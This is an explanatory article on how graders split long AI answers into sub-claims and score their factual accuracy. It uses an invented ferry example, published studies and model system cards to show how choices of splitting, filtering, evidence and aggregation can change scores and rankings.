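# Interpretive flexibility in grading AI outputs that contain many claims

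## What a grader decides when scoring a long answer

Language models tend to answer in paragraphs, and a few paragraphs can make dozens of claims. Some are true, some are false, and some are only implied. To score the accuracy of such an answer, a grader has to break it into sub-claims (statements that can be checked one at a time), look for evidence on each, and combine the verdicts. The grader may be a person or an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's output. Either way, the grader follows a scoring rule, which is the full set of decisions that turns an output into a score. Several rules are usually defensible for the same text, and they can give different scores. Interpretive flexibility is the grader's freedom to choose among them.

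### An invented answer and its twenty sub-claims

Suppose that someone asks a model why the Aldery ferry closed. The ferry, the answer and the records behind the verdicts are all invented.

> The Aldery ferry was a steel boat with a green hull that carried passengers across the River Senn. It began running in 1911, and the county council owned it. In 1968 the council again refused to pay for a new engine. Passenger numbers then fell by half. A toll-free road bridge opened two miles upstream in 1971, and most commuters switched to it. The ferry lost £9,000 in 1972 and made its last crossing in May 1973, with forty people on board. It closed for two reasons, its worn-out engine and the bridge.

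The grader has the council's minutes and accounts. They support 12 of the sub-claims below, contradict 5 and leave 3 open.

| No. | Sub-claim | Verdict | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The ferry was a steel boat. | Supported | Filler |
| 2 | Its hull was green. | Supported | Filler |
| 3 | It carried passengers across the River Senn. | Supported | Filler |
| 4 | It began running in 1911. | Supported | Filler |
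| 5 | The county council owned it. | Supported | |
| 6 | In 1968 the council refused to pay for a new engine. | Supported | |
| 7 | The council had refused before. | False | Implicit: presupposition |
| 8 | Passenger numbers fell by half after the refusal. | Supported | |
| 9 | The refusal caused the fall. | Unsettled | Implicit: suggested cause |
| 10 | A road bridge opened in 1971. | Supported | |
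| 11 | The bridge stood two miles upstream. | False | It stood downstream |
| 12 | The bridge charged no toll. | Supported | |
| 13 | Most commuters switched to the bridge. | Unsettled | |
| 14 | The ferry lost £9,000 in 1972. | False | It lost £4,000 |
| 15 | The last crossing was in 1973. | Supported | |
| 16 | The last crossing was in May. | False | It was in October |
| 17 | Forty people were on board. | Unsettled | |
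| 18 | The worn-out engine helped to close the ferry. | Supported | |
| 19 | The bridge helped to close the ferry. | Supported | |
| 20 | Nothing else of importance closed it. | False | Implicit: completeness |

Filler claims are true but do not help to answer the question. The colour of the hull has nothing to do with the closure.

Three of the twenty sub-claims are implied rather than stated. Sub-claim 7 is a presupposition, since the word "again" assumes an earlier refusal. Sub-claim 9 is a causal link suggested by joining two events with "then". Sub-claim 20 is that the list of causes is complete, which a reader would infer from "two things closed the ferry", but the minutes also give the collapse of a landing stage in 1972 as a cause. A grader who lists only stated claims would find seventeen sub-claims and miss two of the five errors.

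Political fact-checkers constantly deal with implied claims. In *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, Chen, Sriram and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to work backwards from published verdicts on PolitiFact to the yes-or-no questions that the fact-checkers had answered. On average, each claim produced about two literal questions and one implied question. For example, a Facebook post said that Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million of Tesla stock the day before Joe Biden signed an order on electric federal vehicles. The post did not mention insider trading, but the fact-checkers needed to settle whether it had occurred. A T5 model trained on these data, working from the claim alone, recovered 74% of the literal questions and 18% of the implied ones. T5 is small and old by now, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems, but the gap shows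 how a mechanical list of claims can favour literal content over implied content.

### The standard procedure

The usual automated method comes from *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which splits a text into "atomic facts", short statements with one piece of information each, and reports the percentage that a chosen knowledge source supports. Min and colleagues considered whole sentences too coarse to judge, because a sentence from ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, first split each sentence into facts, and human annotators corrected the splits. Other annotators then used English Wikipedia to label each fact Supported, Not-supported or Irrelevant. In the automated version, a program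 retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and an LLM judge labels each fact true or false.

Min and colleagues state three assumptions behind the method: nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source does not contradict itself. They chose biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because this pairing comes close to meeting all three.

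Wei, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form factuality in large language models*, extended the method beyond biographies. Their LongFact is a set of 2,280 GPT-4-generated prompts on 38 topics, and their SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) scores the answers. According to Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, SAFE splits answers with the FActScore prompt, almost unchanged, and then adds two steps. A language model first rewrites each sub-claim to remove vague references and then decides whether it is relevant enough to check. For each relevant sub-claim, SAFE sends five queries to Google Search by default, and a model judges whether the results support the sub-claim. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to be more factual, follows the SAFE practice of adding a request for as many details and examples as possible to each prompt, so the tested answers are longer than a user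 might get.

Decomposing an answer into claims and then verifying them is still the norm. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti et al., 2026) does this in four stages, named Atomizer, Reviser, Retriever and Evaluator, and *ElementCheck* (2026) includes SAFE among the baselines for a newer method. When grading is automated, whoever writes the code and prompts makes the grader's decisions in advance.

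### The decisions in order

A grader first has to decide which sentences contain something to check, and people don't readily agree on this. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had three annotators sort sentences from Microsoft Copilot answers by whether they contained a factual claim. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators scored 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after discussing their disagreements from practice. A bullet point that reads "Investing in renewable energy sources" may be advice or may report what a company did, and the reader can only tell from the line above the list. In the ferry answer, the last sentence is the unclear one. A grader who mistakes it for a recap and skips it misses three sub-claims, including the false one about completeness.

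The grader must next decide how finely to split the answer into claims. Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, use the sentence "Charles Babbage was a French mathematician, philosopher, and food critic". A coarse split into "a French mathematician" and "a philosopher and food critic" produces two false claims, because the real Babbage was an English mathematician and philosopher. If the sentence is split into four claims instead, two of them are true. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson point out that a sentence about plastic bag bans in two states can be divided until it reaches "California exists". Human annotators in the FActScore study split the machine-generated facts further in 18% of cases and merged them in 34%. Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026), in *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, which tests models on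 questions about British government services, found that their automated splitter generally produced two or three more items than a person did.

Splitting an answer into small claims can also lose content. *VeriFact* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an answer that said gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall but left out the condition. Four annotators reviewed 451 facts extracted by SAFE and found 12.68% incomplete, about half of them because a condition was missing. An average of 1.24 facts about timing or cause were also missing per answer. Sub-claim 9 in the ferry example is lost in the same way when the refusal and the fall in passengers become separate items and nobody checks the link between them.

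The grader must then decontextualize each sub-claim, which means rewriting it so that a reader can check it without the surrounding text. "It made its last crossing" needs a name in place of "it". How much more context to add is less obvious. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. A grader who sees only "John Smith supports government regulations" may mark the claim false after a search shows that Smith opposes regulation of health care. They therefore check both the short version and a version with all the context, and see whether the verdict changes. It changed for about one in eight of SAFE's sub-claims when Google Search was the evidence source.

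Published methods disagree about which claims a grader should drop. Opinions and figures of speech are easier to identify because no evidence could settle them, although SAFE, as Song and colleagues tested it, extracted even "I am 1000% better". Relevance is harder to judge. When Song and colleagues ran SAFE's extraction and relevance check on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of those were relevant. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) left out the check in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, arguing that current models rarely write anything completely irrelevant. That may be true of whole sentences, but it is less clearly true of the separate facts a sentence is split into. Min and colleagues split one sentence about the singer Ylona Garcia into eight facts, one of which was that *ASAP* is a TV show. A grader who labels a fact "Irrelevant" must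 still decide whether to count it in the total. The percentages in the FActScore paper add up only if irrelevant facts were counted, which means that an irrelevant fact lowered the score just as an unsupported one would.

The grader next chooses an evidence source, which determines what "supported" means. FActScore checks a biography against the subject's own Wikipedia page. Zhao and colleagues give the example of the actor Lanny Flaherty, whose page omits the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, so a correct statement about the director counts as unsupported even though the film's page confirms it. Their annotators, who could use the whole internet, agreed with FActScore on 70% of 786 facts and with SAFE on 84%. But a wider source is not always better. Majithia and colleagues avoid the open web because outdated advice on benefits or visas is easy to find there. They instead compare each answer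 with an expected answer generated from official pages.

Some sub-claims remain undecided whichever source the grader uses. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results. The results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted under 3% and were inconclusive for 42%. The researchers followed up 15 of the inconclusive claims by hand and could confirm one and weakly contradict another. Because contradictions were rare, they merged the contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class, as FActScore does. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps four labels (supported, irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual) but counts only supported claims as successes. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that a true claim without retrieved support therefore gets the same label as a false one.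 Under this convention, the ferry answer has eight failures, and someone reading the score cannot tell that three of them are only unknown.

Last, the grader combines the verdicts. Let S be the number of supported sub-claims and T the number extracted. Factual precision is

P = S / T,

which for the ferry answer is 12/20, or 0.60. Every item has the same weight, so the green hull counts for as much as the bridge. Precision alone also favours saying little, since a model can raise it by making only a few safe claims. Wei and colleagues therefore added a recall term and took the harmonic mean of the two:

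R = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 when S = 0.

K is the number of supported sub-claims at which an answer earns full recall. With K = 16, the ferry answer has R = 0.75 and F1@K = 0.67. This only loosely measures recall, because any supported sub-claim counts towards K, even filler, and the formula doesn't check whether the important facts are there. The grader also has to choose K. *FactAlign* reports results at K = 100. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all models' answers in a domain, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of *supported* claims, and Majithia and colleagues count the facts in the expected answer. Liu and colleagues object to using the same K for every question, because it can overstate how well an answer covers a simple question and understate how well it covers a complex one.

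Other ways of combining verdicts measure different things. *CREDENCE* (2026), on splitting compound claims, describes both a majority vote among the sub-claims and a strict rule that rejects the whole claim if any sub-claim is refuted. The ferry answer passes the vote but fails the strict rule. The choice of measure can change how real systems rank. In the chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), o3 did marginally better than GPT-4o on the share of incorrect claims (12.7% against 12.9%) but worse on the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%).

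### Flexibility, error and bias

Graders also disagree for reasons other than interpretive flexibility, such as error and bias. A grader who misreads 1971 as 1977 and marks sub-claim 10 false has made an error, which a second look corrects. Sub-claim 13, by contrast, leaves room for interpretation. Passenger numbers halved and a free bridge opened nearby, so one grader infers that most commuters switched while another wants a count, and checking more carefully won't show either to be wrong. A biased grader leans in one direction, for example by giving the benefit of the doubt every time, or only to one company's model. Bias can lead to mistakes, but it can also lead to choices that are each defensible, which makes it harder to spot.

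All three appear in the studies. Min and colleagues examined facts on which two annotators disagreed and attributed about 70% of the disagreements to real debatability, such as whether Chadwick Boseman "was a producer" when he had produced a single music video. Another 21% were mistakes. Overall agreement was high, at about 91%, but biographies are an easy case. When ChatGPT was the judge, most of its errors were unsupported facts marked as supported, which inflated the score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports that LLM judges giving one overall rating were inconsistent and tended to be generous. Over ten runs on the same response, at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one. Averaging over runs would reduce the inconsistency but not the generosity. Correcting both problems would not resolve the cases discussed in *Validating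 LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025), where an item has more than one correct rating.

A short question with one reference answer removes most of these decisions. If the question is what year the Aldery ferry made its last crossing, and the reference answer is 1973, the grader has nothing to split or filter and no K to set. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* distinguishes just three outcomes for such a question: an accurate response, an error, or an abstention, in which the model declines to guess. The question's writer chose the claim and the evidence for it before any model replied. The grader still has a little discretion, such as deciding whether "the early 1970s" is close enough. For this reason, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* treats short-form scores as also depending on a judge's view of whether two answers agree.

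## How much the choice of claims can change a score

The ferry answer scores 60% if the grader counts every sub-claim. Under other defensible rules, the same text with the same verdicts could score anywhere from 50% to 80%, or fail.

| Scoring rule | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count every sub-claim | 12/20 | 60% |
| Leave out the 3 unsettled sub-claims | 12/17 | 71% |
| Leave out the 4 filler claims | 8/16 | 50% |
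| Leave out both | 8/13 | 62% |
| Count five headline claims | 4/5 | 80% |
| Fail the answer for any error | 5 errors | Fail |

A grader may reasonably leave out claims that the council's papers cannot settle, since a missing record is not evidence of a mistake. Leaving out filler is equally defensible. A grader who cares only about the explanation might pick five headline claims: the council refused to pay for an engine (6), the bridge opened (10), the engine and the bridge each helped to close the ferry (18 and 19), and nothing else important did (20). Only the last is false, so the score is 80%, but with five claims each one is worth 20 points. If the grader replaces the bridge's opening with the claim about commuters switching to it (13), the score falls to 60%. If the grader instead keeps the bridge's opening but replaces sub-claim 20, which the answer never states, with the fall in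 passengers (8), the score is 100%.

A grader can predict the direction of some of these changes. Leaving out filler can only lower precision or leave it unchanged, because filler is always true, while leaving out unsettled claims can only raise precision or leave it unchanged.

Unsettled claims make a large difference for real models too. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a family of small models trained on synthetic text based on Wikipedia. The researchers asked each model what it knew about 500 Wikipedia subjects and scored the answers with a variant of FActScore that labels facts supported, contradicted or inconclusive. Their 600-million-parameter model scored 79.3% when inconclusive facts were excluded and 41.7% when they were included. The choice also changed rankings. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini beat Qwen3-0.6B by 77.4% to 65.7% without inconclusive facts but trailed it by 29.5% to 31.6%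 with them. Among the sparse models, which use only part of their network at a time, DeepSeek's led by 1.2 points without inconclusive facts, a gap within the margins of error, while the researchers' own led by 8 points with them.

### Splitting true and false claims

The score also depends on how finely the grader splits the text. Suppose the grader divides sub-claim 10 into three: a bridge opened, it carried a road, and it opened in 1971. All three are true, so the ferry answer's score rises to 14/22, or 64%. If the grader instead divides sub-claim 11 into "the bridge stood upstream" and "the bridge stood two miles upstream", one false item becomes two, and the score drops to 12/21, or 57%.

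But a false claim can have true parts, like the sentence about Babbage, and then splitting it may raise the score. If the grader divides sub-claim 14 into the fact that the ferry lost money in 1972 and the size of the loss, the first part is true and the score rises to 13/21, or 62%. In general, when a false claim splits into n parts and t of them are true, precision changes from S/T to

(S + t) / (T + n − 1).

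The score rises whenever t/(n − 1) is greater than the old precision. For the ferry answer, one true part out of two raises the score, while one out of three lowers it to 59%. Fine splitting therefore helps an answer whose errors are small details in otherwise true sentences, though only experiments can show how much real splitting methods change scores. If any error fails the answer, splitting makes no difference as long as the error still appears in one of the claims.

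### Picking the best of several rules

Now suppose that a grader tries k different rules and reports the highest score. Each rule gives the model's true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A rule chosen in advance would be right on average, but the highest of the k scores will usually be too high, because picking the highest score favours rules with positive errors.

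To find the average size of this gain, let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) its density. All k errors fall below zσ with probability Φ(z)^k. Differentiating gives the density of the largest error, and averaging over it gives

gain = σ · m(k), where m(k) = ∫ z · k · φ(z) · Φ(z)^(k−1) dz.

For five rules, m(5) is 1.16. With σ at 3 percentage points, the reported score is about 3.5 points too high on average.

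Real scoring rules share most of their claims and verdicts, so their errors are correlated. If the correlation between any two rules' errors is ρ, each error can be split into a part common to all the rules and a part specific to one. The common part moves every score equally, so the grader can gain only from the specific part, which has standard deviation σ√(1 − ρ). This reduces the average gain to σ√(1 − ρ) · m(k). The table gives the average gain in percentage points when σ is 3.

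| Rules tried | No correlation | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 1.8 |

The gain grows slowly with the number of rules, so a grader who tries a handful gets most of it. But these figures assume that the rules agree on average, and the ferry rules do not. The five percentages in the earlier table average 64%, and the highest is 16 points above that. Applying the lenient rule to every model would raise all the scores, but it would distort a comparison less than choosing a different rule for each model.

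Companies sometimes say openly that they report the best of several results. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra included the note "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort", where effort means how much reasoning the model does before it answers. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told the magazine that re-running tests under different conditions takes little time and helps with marketing. They also said that Astra's system card, the safety report published with the model, did not always properly explain how OpenAI had run its evaluations. OpenAI was choosing among model settings rather than scoring rules, and some of the difference in scores between settings reflects real ability. The rest is chance, so taking the maximum inflates the score in the way just described.

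### False differences between two models

The same problem arises in comparisons. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and a grader tests the difference between them under five rules, each time accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^5, or 23%. A grader who hopes one model will win has a 12% chance of getting at least one false alarm in its favour.

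Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn made this argument about psychology experiments in *False-Positive Psychology* (2011). They called a researcher's open choices "researcher degrees of freedom" and simulated experiments with no real effect. A researcher who measured two outcomes, correlated at 0.5, and tested each one and their average found a false effect in 9.5% of 15,000 simulated samples. Three independent tests would have given 14%, so correlation lowers the rate here too. When the researcher could also add participants after an unsuccessful first test, adjust for gender, and drop one of three experimental conditions, the rate reached 60.7%.

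To show how this works, Simmons and his co-authors played 20 students either "When I'm Sixty-Four" by the Beatles or an instrumental track. After the researchers adjusted for fathers' ages, the students who heard the Beatles song were nearly a year and a half younger, according to their birth dates, than those who heard the instrumental, and the difference was statistically significant. The choices behind such results can look harmless. When Simmons and colleagues looked through about 30 psychology articles, they found that some researchers discarded reaction times below 100 milliseconds as "too fast" and others discarded anything below 300. No cut-off was necessarily wrong, so a researcher could justify whichever one gave the desired result. A grader has similar freedom when deciding which claims are filler.

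This criticism also applies to someone who computed only one score, as Gelman and Loken (2013) explain in *The garden of forking paths*. Let y be the data and φ the set of choices made in analysing them. A researcher who fixes φ in advance computes the test statistic T(y; φ). Trying many analyses and reporting the best, usually called fishing, gives T(y; φ_best(y)). Gelman and Loken were concerned with a less obvious case, T(y; φ(y)), in which the researcher runs a single analysis but would have run a different one if the data had been different. This is still a problem because the false-alarm rate depends on what the researcher would have done with other data.

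One of Gelman and Loken's examples closely resembles dropping claims from a score. A study of men's arm circumference and their views on economic redistribution used a Danish survey scale on American students, and the effect the researchers expected was not significant. It became significant after they removed two questions that correlated poorly with the rest in the American data. Gelman and Loken accept that this decision may have made perfect sense, but it depended on the data. Similarly, a grader might notice the green hull in the ferry answer and decide to ignore such details. If the hull had really been red, the same grader might have kept the sub-claim and counted it as an error.

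Gelman and Loken say that multiple comparisons matter much less when real differences are large, samples are large and measurements are precise. A model that gets nearly everything right will beat one that gets nearly everything wrong under any sensible rule. The choice of claims can change which model scores higher when the two are close, as successive versions of a model often are.

*An evaluation of four solutions to the forking paths problem* (Rubin, 2017) considers stricter significance thresholds, preregistration (recording the analysis plan in advance), sensitivity analyses and abandoning the standard testing framework. Testing each of the five rules at the 1% level would bring the chance of a false difference back to 5%, but the grader would have to know how many rules could have been used, which is hard to count when most were never tried. A sensitivity analysis is easier, because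 the grader just publishes the score under each defensible rule, as *It's All Training* did with and without inconclusive facts. Simmons and his co-authors proposed something similar, that anyone who excludes observations should also report the result with them included.

### Errors per claim and errors per answer

A pass-or-fail rule becomes much harder to pass as answers get longer. If each claim is right with probability a, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims has no errors with probability a^n. At 95% accuracy per claim, 60% of 10-claim answers would have no errors, but only 36% of 20-claim answers and 13% of 40-claim answers. Accuracy per claim would have to reach 98.3% for a 40-claim answer to have an even chance of having no errors.

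OpenAI has reported error rates both per claim and per answer in several system cards. In the GPT-5 card of August 2025, it reported that 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims were incorrect and that its answers averaged 7.2 correct claims, which implies about 7.5 claims per answer. If errors were independent, about 29% of answers would contain at least one. OpenAI reported that 4.8% contained at least one *major* incorrect claim. For the other three models in the same chart, the same calculation gives between 48% and 70%, while the reported figures are between 12% and 22%. Part of the gap must come from counting only major errors, and part probably comes from errors clustering in the same answers. The published averages aren't enough to separate the two effects, so the grader's idea of what is major could have a large effect on the result.

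When it introduced GPT-5.2, OpenAI noted that error rates per claim are far lower than rates per answer because most answers contain many claims. According to values that the news site Aigazine took from the chart in the GPT-5.2 card, 0.8% of GPT-5.2's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers had a major error. For GPT-5 Thinking, the figures were 1.1% and 7.3%. Compared with the August 2025 card, GPT-5 Thinking's rate per claim was about a quarter as high, but its rate per answer was about 50% higher. The two cards are not directly comparable, because OpenAI may have changed the prompts, the grader or the model version. Still, someone comparing them could use the rate per claim to say that GPT-5 had become more accurate, or the rate per answer to say that it had become less accurate.

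A model's claims can also become more accurate while the share of its answers containing an error barely falls. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes a test on ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors. Compared with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often. OpenAI attributed this to GPT-5.5 making more claims per answer. For example, if errors are independent, a model that makes 20 claims per answer and gets 5% of them wrong will have an error in 64% of its answers. A successor that makes 25 claims per answer and gets 4% wrong will also have an error in 64% of its answers.

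OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) is the most recent of these cards to use both measures. An LLM judge with web access looked for errors on three sets of difficult prompts, and OpenAI reported the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. The answer-level measure included any error, while the version in OpenAI's GPT-5.2 card included only major ones. OpenAI summarised the results for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models released, as a reduction of roughly 60% in "factual error rates" compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. The two measures can fall by different amounts, which a single percentage doesn't show. If each answer contains 20 claims and errors are independent, cutting the error rate per claim by 60%, from 5% to 2%, reduces the share of answers with an error by only 48%, from 64% to 33%.

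A month later, the hallucination section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used different measures again. It measured whether an answer contained any error and whether it repeated the particular error that a user had reported, but gave no error rate per claim. As a result, readers cannot follow one consistent error rate from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. This doesn't show that OpenAI chose whichever measure was most flattering, and there are good reasons to change an evaluation as models improve.

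### Matches that arise by chance

Some grading rules reward an answer for the claims that match a target and ignore the rest, which gives long answers an advantage. Suppose a model makes 30 vague guesses about why a ferry closed, such as money trouble, bad weather or a change of ownership, and each has a 10% chance of matching something in the council's minutes. If the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%, even if the model knows nothing about the ferry.

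Thirty such guesses would produce three matches on average by chance, so a single match is worse than chance, but a grader who notices it may still take it as a sign of knowledge. Factual precision would reveal the problem because it counts the misses in the denominator. If the 30 guesses are only five different ideas in different words, the chance of at least one match falls to 41%. Graders face the same difficulty with written explanations of a model's internal activations, which may make many loose statements about what the model was processing.

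OpenAI now adjusts scores for length on HealthBench, a health benchmark that grades answers against a rubric, because longer answers have more opportunities to meet the rubric's positive criteria. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its raw score, and each additional 500 characters lowers the score by 2.99 points out of 100. OpenAI estimated the size of this penalty by running several of its models at different levels of verbosity. On the raw scores, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-5 by 64.2 to 63.1, but its answers averaged 4,222 characters, compared with 2,904 for GPT-5. After the adjustment, GPT-5 led by 57.7 to 50.9. Adjusting for length is also a choice, since some of the extra length may have been useful to the person asking.

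### Why claims from one answer are not independent

The calculations so far mostly treat errors as independent, but claims in the same answer tend to be right or wrong together. A model that confuses the Aldery ferry with another one will probably get the ferry's owner, opening date and passenger numbers wrong. One hundred answers with 20 claims each produce 2,000 verdicts, but these carry less information than verdicts on 2,000 claims from separate answers.

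Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of claims per answer and r is the correlation between verdicts within an answer. With 20 claims per answer and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 2.9, so the 2,000 verdicts give only as much information as about 690 independent ones. At a precision of 60%, the standard error rises from 1.1 to 1.9 percentage points. If a grader compares two equally accurate models on separate sets of answers like these and treats every verdict as independent, a test designed to find a false difference 5% of the time will find one about 25% of the time.

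The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap, which treats the whole answer as the unit of data. A program draws questions at random from the original set, with replacement, until it has as many as the original set. Some questions appear more than once and others not at all, but each draw includes every claim in the answer to that question. The program computes the score, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the results as a confidence interval. To compare two models, it draws the same questions for both, so that an unusually easy selection does not favour either.

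Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov (2026), in *Trust Before Fusion*, used this method to compare systems that answer questions from retrieved text and images, some of which they had deliberately made misleading. They tested 110 questions in 16 versions each, giving 1,760 answers per system. Because the versions of a question are closely related, they kept all 16 together in every bootstrap sample. Their Field-Selector, a method for choosing which evidence to trust, scored 1.5 points higher than a simpler method that looked only at the reliability of the text. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.6 to 3.6 points, so the advantage could have been due to chance.

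This interval accounts only for the choice of questions. Eletter and colleagues point out that it holds the answers and the judge's scores fixed. It therefore doesn't measure how the result might change under another scoring rule, and their paper uses two. In the main evaluation, an LLM judge labelled each whole answer supported (1), partially supported (0.5), uncertain (0.25) or unsupported (0). The researchers also split the answers to 25 of the questions into claims and gave uncertain claims 0. Giving the ferry answer's three unsettled sub-claims 0.25 each would raise its score from 60% to 64%.

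The leading method differed between the two evaluations. Field-Selector came first on whole answers, with 0.816 against 0.804 for a related method, Soft-Conductor. On separate claims, Soft-Conductor led by 0.833 to 0.828. The treatment of uncertainty may have contributed to this reversal, but the claim-level evaluation also used fewer questions and scored claims instead of whole answers. Soft-Conductor's lead was 0.005 on 25 questions, so the reversal could easily be noise.

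## Experiments that score the same text with different ways of splitting it

The cleanest way to measure the effect of splitting is to keep a set of texts fixed and change only how the grader divides them, so that any change in the scores comes from the grading. If all the scores rise or fall together, readers may misjudge how accurate the models are but can still compare them. If the ranking of the models changes, then comparisons between them, which are the main use of most of these scores, become unreliable too.

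### Six ways to split 6,000 biographies

Wanner and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind. They took biographies of 500 people written by 12 language models, which Min and colleagues had released, and split the same texts with six methods. Four of the methods are prompts that ask a language model to list the facts in a sentence. One prompt comes from FActScore, one comes from WiCE (a dataset of claims in Wikipedia), and one tells the model to split "as much as possible". Wanner and colleagues wrote the fourth, R-ND. The fifth method also gives the model a grammatical analysis of the sentence. In the sixth, a program called PredPatt splits the sentence by its grammar, and a language model turns the pieces into readable English.

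R-ND takes its name from Bertrand Russell's logical atomism and from neo-Davidsonian semantics, a theory of how sentences describe events. Each sub-claim should give one property of one thing or one relation between two things. Wanner and colleagues split 21 example sentences this way by hand and put a selection of them in the prompt. The examples seem to matter more than the instructions, because the FActScore prompt and the "as much as possible" prompt use the same examples with different instructions and produced nearly the same number of sub-claims.

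| Method | Sub-claims per biography | Supported by the original sentence | Average FActScore | GPT-4's lead over ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-ND | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% | 2.9 points |
| "As much as possible" | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% | 4.0 points |
| FActScore | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% | 3.7 points |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% | −1.2 points |
| Prompt with grammar | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% | 2.6 points |
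| WiCE | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% | 3.4 points |

Apart from PredPatt, the averages are within 2.3 points of each other, even though R-ND produces more than twice as many sub-claims as WiCE. Scores for individual models differ more. Alpaca 13B, for example, scored 35.1% with the WiCE prompt and 40.8% with the FActScore prompt. PredPatt's average is low partly because 14% of its sub-claims do not follow from the sentence they came from. For example, it turned a mention of "civil rights" into the sub-claim "Rights are civil", which Wikipedia is unlikely to support.

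The splitting method changed the models' ranking less than their scores. Four of the six methods put all 12 models in the same order. The WiCE prompt swapped two pairs of adjacent models, which were 0.4 and 0.3 points apart. Only PredPatt changed which model came first, moving GPT-4 from first to third, behind ChatGPT and Alpaca 65B. A grader would find PredPatt hard to defend, so its result is weak evidence that reasonable splitting can reorder models.

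A comparison with the original FActScore results suggests that whether refusals are kept in the data matters more than how the text is split. Min and colleagues had reported 60.4% for ChatGPT and 59.9% for GPT-4. When Wanner and colleagues ran the same prompt on the same biographies, ChatGPT scored 52.2% and GPT-4 55.9%, and Vicuna 13B dropped from fifth place to eighth. They used a cheaper model to do the splitting, but they also kept refusals, such as apologies for having no information about a person, and these are probably the main cause. When they removed sub-claims that the original sentence did not support, ChatGPT lost fewer than 2% of its sub-claims, yet its score rose to 59.9%. Removing so few could raise the score that much only if whole answers, presumably refusals, dropped out of the average.

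### What DecompScore measures

The third column of the table shows DecompScore, which Wanner and colleagues propose as a measure of a splitting method's quality. An LLM judge decides whether each sub-claim is supported by the sentence it came from, and DecompScore is the average number of supported sub-claims per biography. The score ignores whether sub-claims are true, so those split faithfully from a false sentence count as much as any others.

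In one example, Wanner and colleagues split a sentence about the mathematician John Nash by hand into 12 sub-claims. The sentence says that he showed an early aptitude for mathematics and earned bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject in 1948, both at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. The WiCE prompt produces four sub-claims: one for the aptitude, one for each degree with its subject, place and date, and one for the institute's change of name. The FActScore prompt produces nine, but several repeat an earlier one with a detail added. The nine include the bachelor's degree, the master's degree, both degrees together, both with the institute, both with the institute's new name, and all of that with the year.

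If the sentence contains one error and is otherwise correct, its score depends on both how it is split and where the error is.

| Split | Sub-claims | Score if the year is wrong | Score if Nash had no bachelor's degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12 | 83% | 67% |
| FActScore prompt | 9 | 89% | 44% |
| WiCE prompt | 4 | 50% | 75% |

The FActScore split mentions the year once, so a wrong year makes only one of its nine sub-claims false, but it mentions the bachelor's degree five times. The WiCE split attaches the year to both degrees and mentions the bachelor's degree once. Neither split is always more lenient, which may be why large differences on single sentences mostly cancel out over 6,000 biographies. Many sentences leave less room for disagreement about how to split them. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), human annotators and ChatGPT produced the same number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences.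 ChatGPT produced more claims for 48 sentences and fewer for 18.

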